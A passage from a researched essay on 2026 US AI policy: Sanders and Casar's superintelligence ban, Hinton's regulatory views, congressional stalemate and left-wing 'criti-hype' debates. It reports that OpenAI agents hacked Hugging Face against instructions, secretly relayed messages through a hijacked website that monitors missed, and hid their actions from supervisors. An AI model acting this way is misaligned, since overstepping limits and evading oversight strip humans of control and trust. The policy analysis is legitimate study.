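None of the three companies had replied publicly when The Next Web reported on the letter that day. Their actions in the following weeks look more like a response to the July incidents than to Sanders. OpenAI gave details of a two-week pause in training and of new security controls after the Hugging Face hack (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). It then released Astra on 3 September, 24 days after the letter.

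Amodei defended his support for regulation in a post on X. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, had accused him of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license drivers. By late September, Anthropic was calling for companies to slow the development of the most advanced models, and OpenAI and SpaceX had backed the call. In *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, Ma (2026) reports that Hinton considered this better than nothing but not good enough. He wanted the government to have independent evaluators who test the models.

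### What the superintelligence bill would ban

Sanders announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September, the day OpenAI released Astra. He unveiled it on 23 September with Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Axios described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. The bill would limit AI itself, unlike his data center bill, which would limit the buildings that AI companies use.

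In their official summary, Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, define superintelligence in two ways, and a system would need to meet only one of them:

- It matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or someone could easily modify it to do so.
- It can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

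The first definition is much broader than the usual meaning of superintelligence, because AI would only have to match people, not far exceed the best of them. The summary doesn't specify whether it has to match experts or average adults. If average adults are the standard, a model that writes software, drafts contracts and solves physics problems better than most adults probably qualifies already. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. The new federal agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, so it might have to begin with products that millions of people use.

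Sanders may not intend this. He wrote on X that he wanted to ban "an artificial mind smarter than any human", and his office's press release refers to AI that surpasses human intelligence. Both set a far higher bar. The press release also lists systems that can subvert a shutdown command among those the bill would ban, while under the summary the agency would supervise the removal of that ability. A company would need to know which version applied before it trained its next model.

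The second definition also has a problem, because nobody can safely test whether an AI system could overthrow a government. Evaluators would have to test component abilities, such as hacking, deceiving people or avoiding shutdown, and then judge whether together they would be enough to do it.

### The pause, the new department and the penalties

Besides the permanent ban, the bill would pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had set rules. After that, companies would need federal approval before deploying advanced systems. The department would monitor the most advanced AI from development onwards, with advice from a board of independent experts.

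A person who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could face the "corporate death penalty", which normally means the government dissolves it. The US would also seek international agreements against superintelligence and use export controls to stop other countries from building it.

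The bill may be the strongest protection against mass unemployment that Sanders has proposed, although neither the summary nor the press release mentions jobs. Hinton's argument at Georgetown applies once AI is at least as capable as people at everything employers pay for. If the government actually stopped companies from building AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks, AI would never reach that point, and displaced workers would still have something to offer employers. The bill would do less for call center workers, because a company could still replace them with software that is good only at answering customers.

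ITIF (2026), the pro-technology think tank that had criticized the Senate staff's jobs estimate, called the ban a profound mistake. Its president, Daniel Castro, argued that more capable AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower families' costs. This objection is strong against the broad definition, which could rule out general research assistants. It is weaker against a ban on AI smarter than any human, because companies could still develop AI for many specific medical problems.

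Some people in the industry supported the bill. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thought superintelligence could go extremely well or extremely badly and that people shouldn't gamble on the outcome. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only for himself, thought the current path would most likely end in existential catastrophe. Their support is notable because they work for companies the bill would restrict, but the views of a few employees don't show what most of their colleagues think.

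Cappelletti gave the bill little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree even on milder rules. Like Sanders's other AI bills, it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### The briefing of 16 September

Sanders invited senators of both parties to a private briefing between the announcement and the unveiling. In his letter, quoted in *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* (Curi, 2026), he called for "SERIOUS discussions" of AI and the "extraordinary dangers" it poses for humanity. He cited a post by Jacob Coxon, who had just quit Anthropic because he thought neither it nor OpenAI, his previous employer, took those dangers seriously enough.

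The speakers were Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent researchers who had investigated the Hugging Face hack. Sanders scheduled one hour and invited nobody from the AI companies to speak. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* reports that in 2023 senators held forums where technology executives could explain what rules they would accept. Leaving the companies out avoided that conflict of interest, but it also meant that senators heard from three people who were already worried, with nobody there to challenge them.

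Cotra's subject may have been the most useful for writing a law. OpenAI agents had also taken over a German website and used it to pass messages to one another, and no monitoring system caught them. Two outside researchers found the messages by searching the internet. If companies can miss an incident like this, they won't report it under a law that relies on self-reporting.

After addressing the senators, Hinton told reporters at the Capitol that Congress might have only one year left to impose safety measures, Ma reports. He later said the audience had responded particularly well to a comparison between regulating AI and the way the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes sure that medicines are safe. Little else about the discussion has become public. Sanders invited senators from both parties to the "bipartisan" briefing, but his office does not appear to have published a list of those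 who came, so it is unclear how many Republicans attended.

Hinton said the briefing had made him slightly more optimistic about politicians, but he noted that the senators who chose to attend were more concerned about AI than most and did not represent Congress as a whole. He was speaking on the podcast Smart Girl Dumb Questions in a 6 October interview that Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026) summarizes in Chinese.

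The briefing seems to have dealt little, if at all, with jobs. Sanders's invitation and Hinton's reported remarks afterwards were both about danger to humanity. Sanders still raised job losses elsewhere that month, warning of tens of millions in his Riverside Church speech. He may have thought Republicans would be more willing to discuss rogue AI than a tax on robots or public ownership of companies.

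Hinton discussed jobs again in the October interview. According to Huxiu, he said AI will first automate clearly defined computer tasks, such as basic programming and data analysis. Employers will then have to work out how anyone can become an experienced worker if AI does the work beginners used to learn on.

He also described using GPT to test an idea for an algorithm from 30 years earlier. The AI designed the experiment, ran the code and returned results within minutes, work that would once have taken him a week. Hinton still chose the problem and decided what the results meant. His example supports the view that AI helps experts, but he had decades of experience to draw on, and an assistant who might once have run the experiment for him would have less reason to welcome AI.

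### Steering or braking

In an interview with The Atlantic on 24 September, the day after Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill, Hinton said that regulation should work like a car's steering wheel, not like its brakes. He said its purpose is not to stop people from developing things or getting rich by doing so. Stan (2026) sums up the bill with the words "You hit the brakes" in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*.

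Hinton has nevertheless supported a prohibition on superintelligence. In October 2025, he signed a statement organized by the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded. The statement called for the prohibition to last until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developing superintelligence would be safe and controllable. The findings in the draft of Sanders's data center bill (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) list Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among those who called for the prohibition. Hinton does not appear to have endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill.

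| | Hinton | Sanders and Casar |
|---|---|---|
| Developing more advanced AI | Continue, with regulation | Pause until a new department has set rules |
| Releasing advanced AI | Developers must first show that it is safe | Developers must first get federal approval |
| Superintelligence | Prohibit until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it | Prohibit permanently |

Hinton and Sanders agree most about how AI should be released. Both want someone outside the company to check a powerful system before customers get it, and a regulator that can refuse approval can stop a system as well as guide its development. They also disagree less about superintelligence than it seems, because a later Congress could repeal a "permanent" ban if scientists and the public changed their minds.

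Hinton and Sanders disagree most about what companies may do before the rules exist. Hinton said on the podcast that AI development won't really stop, because it is too valuable in science, medicine and education and the economic interests behind it are too strong. Sanders could answer the first reason by saying that a pause only postpones those benefits. The second is a prediction about politics, and events so far have supported it.

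Hinton's deadline makes his position harder to defend. Congress created its newest cabinet department, Homeland Security, unusually fast after the attacks of September 2001. Even so, nine months passed between President Bush's proposal in June 2002 and March 2003, when most of the department's agencies, which already existed, moved into it. If Congress took up a Department of AI in January 2027 and worked just as quickly, the department would open in October 2027, 13 months after Hinton gave Congress one year, and would still have to write its rules. Hinton's plan would let companies keep developing more powerful AI in the meantime, which Sanders's would not.

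The deadline is only a rough guess. Hinton told reporters one year, then three weeks later said one or two. He worries that AI is starting to help build its successors, which could make progress much faster, but nobody can work out a date from that.

AI also differs from medicines in when it can cause harm. A drug mostly endangers the public once people take it, so a check before sale comes in time. The OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal safety exercise, and a test before release would not have prevented that. The FDA also controls when companies may begin testing a drug on people. An equivalent for AI would need some control over development, which Sanders's department would have.

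Tests of AI are also less reliable than tests of drugs because a model, unlike a drug, can behave better when it is being tested. The OpenAI agents hid what they were doing from the people supervising them. Independent evaluators, unlike company staff, would have no financial reason to overlook a problem, but a model could deceive them too.

Drug regulation is also slow. Companies spend years on trials before they apply, and the FDA then aims to decide on a standard application within ten months of accepting it. If AI models had to wait that long, many would be out of date before they were released. Hinton's proposal could therefore slow AI considerably, even though he doesn't want regulation to act as a brake.

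The two men also treat the companies' own warnings differently. In November, Hinton told Channel 4 News that he was pleased Anthropic was warning about its technology, and predicted an AI "Chernobyl" (Kennedy, 2026, *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*). Sanders cites similar warnings from executives as a reason to take the decision away from them. Some critics on the left think such warnings help the companies.

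### What Congress did

Congress also had several milder bills before it. The day before the briefing, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. This may have been the bill Hawley introduced a year earlier to have the government evaluate advanced models, which went to the Senate Commerce Committee on 29 September 2025. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists that bill's fine as at least $1 million for each day of a violation.

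Another proposal before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would rely on independent verification of the most advanced AI. An August article in Fortune (2026) compared this to financial auditing and argued that most of the expertise in testing such models is now inside the companies that build them. A profession of outside evaluators could change that, and insurers could use its findings to decide what to charge AI companies. The bill seems close to what Hinton asked for, though he wanted the government to have its own evaluators.

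The most promising effort was in the Commerce Committee, where the Republican chair, Ted Cruz, was negotiating with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Senators had been on recess when Sanders announced his ban, and *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) reported that they would not return until 14 September. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week.

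OpenAI supported the committee's talks, but Gold and Wu (2026) reported four days later, in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, that Congress was far from a consensus. OpenAI had also asked Congress for mandatory national rules based on requirements it said it already met. Such rules would not have made OpenAI change much, but they could still be useful if they forced careless rivals to catch up.

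The talks had stalled by the end of the month. In *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), Cruz and Klobuchar said the committee would not act before the November election. Cruz said he was frustrated that the parties had not agreed on a text. The committee could not amend and vote on a bill until the "lame duck" session, the few weeks between the election and the start of the next Congress. No AI safety bill appears to have passed either chamber by early December.

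### What the White House did

President Trump preferred voluntary arrangements. Executive Order 14409 let AI companies choose whether to submit their most advanced models for government review before release. In August, five Democratic senators complained that the administration's oversight was unpredictable and its standards for judging national security risks were opaque, according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office.

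PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described AI executives publicly asking for regulation by mid-September, while neither Trump nor Congress hurried to provide it. This was unusual for an industry, and it weakens the explanation that there was no law simply because the companies blocked it. However, asking for regulation in general is easier than accepting a particular rule.

Trump met AI executives at the White House on 29 September, the day news broke that the Senate talks had stalled. House Speaker Mike Johnson, who appeared with them, promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). The meeting produced voluntary commitments, which the administration named the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord has little in common with Sanders's ban, because the administration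 uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI.

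## The dispute on the left over whether such warnings help the AI companies

Sanders's campaign against superintelligence put him at odds with writers on the left who share his view of billionaires. They think warnings about all-powerful AI help the companies that sell it, even when the warning comes from a critic like Hinton. They call this criti-hype, meaning criticism of a technology that spreads its makers' exaggerated claims about its power by repeating them. The socialist magazine Jacobin published an argument for this charge and one against it on consecutive days in September 2026.

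### The charge of criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" in 2021. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applies it to social media and biotechnology as well as AI.

Facebook's owner, Meta, for example, benefits if investors believe that its ads are uncannily good at making people buy things. Belshaw writes in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* that the writer Cory Doctorow calls this imagined power a "mind-control ray". A critic who warns that Facebook controls people's minds repeats the company's sales pitch, and an advertiser may conclude mainly that the ads work.

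The best-known people to make the charge about AI are the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who also criticized the Senate staff's jobs estimate. Their argument and those of their allies come to this:

1. AI is much weaker than its makers claim. Bender and Hanna describe it as elaborate autocomplete, which pieces words together without understanding them and often makes things up.
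2. Calling AI dangerously powerful tells investors that it is powerful. Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who warn of extinction are really saying that their work deserves unprecedented investment.
3. Such talk draws attention away from present harms. In Scientific American, Bender and Hanna list wrongful arrests, surveillance, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that cheats workers of pay.
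4. People who warn about all-powerful AI therefore help the companies, whether or not they mean to.

The journalist Paris Marx made the third point in October 2026, calling talk of AI wiping out humanity "a mix of science fiction and delusion" that distracts from real harm (Goodman 2026, *Regulation Should Target AI’s Current Harms, Not Superintelligence Possibilities*). Branko Marcetic argues in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) that exaggeration also encourages armies and hospitals to use AI that isn't ready, and makes their staff more likely to accept its mistakes.

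The charge also applies to warnings about jobs. LPE Project's *The Real AI Threat Is the Bubble Not the Apocalypse* argues that employers use the threat of replacement to make people accept harder work, lower pay and less security. Suppose 100 call center agents want a raise of $2 an hour, and their employer replies that a chatbot could replace them. If they believe it and drop the demand, the employer saves about $400,000 a year, even if the chatbot could not have done the job. In an October interview with Hayes (2026), in *AI Is Class Warfare. Workers Are Fighting Back*, Hanna similarly called AI "a cudgel against the working class."

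This version of the charge should trouble Hinton and Sanders most, because an employer could quote either of them in that negotiation. But if a chatbot could replace the agents, they would be no better off believing otherwise. They would need a contract that limits how the employer uses AI, and they are more likely to demand one if they take the threat seriously.

### The criticism of Hinton

Hinton's critics also object to how he has ranked AI's dangers. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's team on AI ethics, wrote a paper with Bender and others that called language models "stochastic parrots". The paper warned, among other things, that the models pick up bias from their training text. Gebru lost her job in December 2020 in a dispute over the paper, though Google said she had resigned. Hinton was working at Google at the time.

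When CNN asked Hinton about these earlier critics in May 2023, he said their concerns were not as "existentially serious" as the prospect of AI becoming more intelligent than people and taking over. Meredith Whittaker, who had organized protests at Google and now runs the messaging service Signal, told Fast Company that Hinton hadn't shown up when Gebru and others were taking real risks. Later that year, Hinton told Rolling Stone that bias and discrimination needed urgent attention, but that he still saw a more serious threat in machines replacing people as the most intelligent beings.

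Whittaker's complaint is about solidarity, and it could be entirely fair even if Hinton is right about the danger. Hinton's ranking depends on how likely a takeover is. At the 10 percent chance he has given for AI wiping out humanity, the expected loss is 800 million lives, far more than any present harm from AI. If the chance is practically zero, Gebru's concerns are more serious because the harm is real.

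The episode offers some support for the third step of the charge. Google parted with a researcher who wrote about bias in the kind of product it makes, while hundreds of industry leaders signed a 2023 statement about the risk of extinction. Companies seem to find it easier to discuss a future catastrophe than faults in their current products.

### The reply in Jacobin

Phillips (2026), in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, defends Sanders and the people in the industry who have spoken out. Leigh Phillips accepts that the suspicion is reasonable. Silicon Valley oversold cryptocurrency and the metaverse, and earlier predictions of doom, from the Y2K computer bug to runaway nanotechnology, came to nothing. But he points out that in the fable about the boy who cried wolf, there really are wolves. His argument runs roughly as follows:

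1. Earlier false alarms don't show that this one is false, and neither does the fact that somebody profits from it. Only evidence about AI can settle that.
2. Much of the alarm comes from people outside the industry, including academics and regulators. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, has warned of risks to the banking system.
3. AI could therefore be far more dangerous than the skeptics admit, even if extinction is unlikely.
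4. The left should confront the danger with union power and state regulation together.

Jacobin describes that last step as a "pincer movement", and warns against treating whistleblowers as tech bros or construction workers as class traitors. A union contract can stop an employer from replacing its own staff, but few private sector workers have one. Congress could bind every company by law but has so far passed nothing. Unions could also use their bargaining power over the companies that build AI. An August article in Jacobin argues that public opposition to AI puts the construction unions in a good position to demand safety measures, job protection and a share of the profits in return for building data centers.

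Other writers on the left took the same side as Phillips. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, told readers of The Nation to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation. In February, Kagan-Kans (2026), in *The left is missing out on AI*, had complained that the left hated, mocked and ignored AI all at once. These attitudes are less contradictory than they sound, because people can lose their jobs to poor AI if employers believe in it.

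### What divides them

The two sides disagree mainly about the first step of the charge, whether AI is or soon will be as powerful as the warnings imply. The steps about investors and attention could be true either way, since a warning can be accurate and still benefit the companies. But if AI is only elaborate autocomplete, Hinton has been giving its makers free publicity for abilities it doesn't have.

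On that question, the events of 2026 support Phillips. AI solved famous open problems in mathematics, and OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face despite instructions to stay off the internet. "Autocomplete" may still describe how companies first train these models, but it is a poor description of what they can do.

None of this shows that AI will kill everyone. The magazine publisher Nathan Robinson asked in September how it would do so, and whether a robot would set up a secret lab to make a virus. The AI-designed viruses that Sanders mentioned in his August letter show that AI can already do part of this. But scientists did the laboratory work themselves, and a system that breaks into a website is still far from one that could run such a project against determined opposition. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade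 above 10 percent, but this is one informed person's judgment, which no experiment can check.

The idea that such warnings are only marketing has also become harder to defend. Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic in September, wrote that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". Sincerity doesn't make them right, but it counts against Seymour's claim that the industry has been playing "a PR game". Yoshua Bengio said in Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) that governments should criminalize attempts to build AI that could overpower people and had its own self-interest, a position few companies would use in their marketing.

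### Investors and the public

The evidence better supports the second step of the charge, about investors. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and investors still bought the largest initial public offering in history. In *The Superintelligence Racket*, which *In These Times* published on the day trading began, Alberto Toscano compares the industry to a racketeer who creates a danger and then charges for protection from it.

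The prospectus is weak evidence that the warnings attracted investors. It devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, but American companies have to disclose serious risks when they sell shares, and their lawyers have good reason to list everything they can think of. The sale shows only that the warnings didn't frighten investors away. Anthropic's revenue was also growing very fast, which would have attracted investors without any talk of extinction.

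Warnings also hurt the companies. Ford (2026), in *The Data Center Backlash Is a Rare Bright Spot in American Politics*, argues that the industry cheerfully sold AI as harmful to ordinary people's interests, and that the public turned against it in response. Electricity bills also explain some of the opposition, but on Ford's account the industry's own sales pitch has helped stop data centers from being built.

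Dismissing the warnings can help the companies too. After Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slowdown in September, President Trump said the industry's warnings were exaggerated and that he wanted to keep the country's lead over China, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies, not Congress, should be responsible for policing safety. Bender and Hanna, who also dismiss the warnings, want stricter rules on the AI that companies already sell, but a politician can use the same dismissal to argue for no rules at all.

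Some writers on the left think the argument about hype misses the point. Blix notes in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* that calling something hype is a technical claim about what it can do. Blix thinks the trouble comes from the political projects that AI serves, and that ending the exaggeration would remove little of it. Garrison Lovely had earlier reached a related conclusion in *My cover story in Jacobin*, that the divide that matters is between people who want to make AI more profitable and people who want to make it more human. Sanders would probably agree with both, since his question about who should control AI matters whether AI replaces half of all workers or only lets employers watch them more closely.

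### The conservative version

Conservatives have made a similar charge against Sanders for a different purpose. The day after he announced the superintelligence bill, the conservative outlet Townhall published *Bernie Sanders’ War on Big Tech Just Became Their Perfect Ad Campaign*, in which Bolt (2026) argued that the bill served Big Tech's marketing and put American innovation and leadership at risk. Townhall had already published *Bernie Sanders Says the Socialist Part Out Loud* in June, in which Charles (2026) objected to Sanders's plan for the government to own half of the major AI companies.

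Bolt's two complaints are hard to reconcile. If the companies' product is mostly marketing, banning its most advanced form should do little damage to American leadership. And a bill that threatens developers with 20 years in prison would be an unusually risky way to promote that product.

*Bernie Sanders Uses AI Extinction Fears to Push for Government Regulation* (Chastain, 2026) makes a better argument, that Sanders's rules could strengthen the tech monopolies he opposes. Suppose federal approval of a new model cost $50 million. For Anthropic, that would be less than a tenth of a percent of a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate, while a startup might not be able to raise the money. Toscano reports the same worry from the left. Critics of the slowdown that Anthropic's chief executive proposed saw it as a way for the leading companies to agree on a pace and use regulation to hold back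 new rivals.

The worry is reasonable, but it is an argument about how to write the rules. Congress could charge fees in proportion to revenue, or exempt models too small to be dangerous. A pause on advanced AI would restrain the leading companies directly, but it could also protect them from new rivals, as could the halt to data centers.

### Sanders and Bannon at the Pro-Human Assembly

Some conservatives accused Sanders of helping Big Tech, but he and the conservative Steve Bannon, a White House strategist in Trump's first term, both spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on 15 September 2026. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2025 statement against superintelligence that Hinton signed, organized the event. Several hundred people came, according to *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026). The speakers also included religious leaders and parents whose children had died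 by suicide after talking to chatbots, so at least that day, concern about the future did not displace concern about a present harm.

Bannon took the stage after Sanders and echoed his attack on the industry's power, saying that Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs" (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*). Both men wanted much tougher restrictions on AI, but they disagreed about who should impose them and about China. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with President Xi Jinping that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Bannon wanted to cut China off from American AI and chips before turning to rules at home. He thought Congress would take too long, so the president should act alone.

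Sanders and Bannon are closer on chips than they sound, because Sanders's data center bill would also stop exports of AI chips to China, though only until China adopted comparable safeguards. Bannon's ban has no such condition, which would leave China little reason to sign a treaty.

Sanders and Bannon agree much less on what workers should get. Sanders told the assembly that AI could eliminate tens of millions of jobs, and his bills would give the public a half stake in the AI companies and require union jobs at new data centers. Bannon shares some ground with him on redistribution, having called for higher taxes on the rich, but does not appear to have backed public ownership or a larger role for unions in decisions about AI. He also supports President Trump, who moved in 2025 to end collective bargaining for hundreds of thousands of federal workers.

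Bannon's preference for executive action widens this gap. A president can restrict exports by order, and perhaps slow some AI development, but needs Congress to impose a tax or set up a fund that pays people. If the alliance succeeded the way Bannon wants, Sanders would get part of his safety program and almost none of his economic program.

### Whether workers and safety need the same laws

The alliance works best where a single law would protect both jobs and safety, because people who care about only one of them could still support it. The clearest example is a pause on developing more capable AI. It would give researchers time to learn how to control AI and, like the superintelligence ban, would delay AI that can match workers at everything.

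Hinton's proposal that companies prove their AI safe before releasing it would address safety but not job losses. A system could pass every test for hacking, deception and bioweapons and still replace everyone who works at a call center. Approval might even speed up job losses, because cautious employers would trust an approved system sooner.

Pausing AI development and testing new models for safety would affect jobs differently. Suppose a call center has 100 agents, today's AI can take over 30 of their jobs, and next year's model could take over 90. During a pause, 70 agents stay employed. If safety testing merely delays the new model by six months, 60 of those 70 keep their jobs for six more months and are then replaced by a safer AI.

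Those 60 agents would still need a union contract, a job guarantee or a share of the profits, and safety advocates have no particular reason to fight for any of these. Hinton supports a basic income, but this is separate from his proposal for testing. Phillips is therefore right that the left needs union power as well as regulation.
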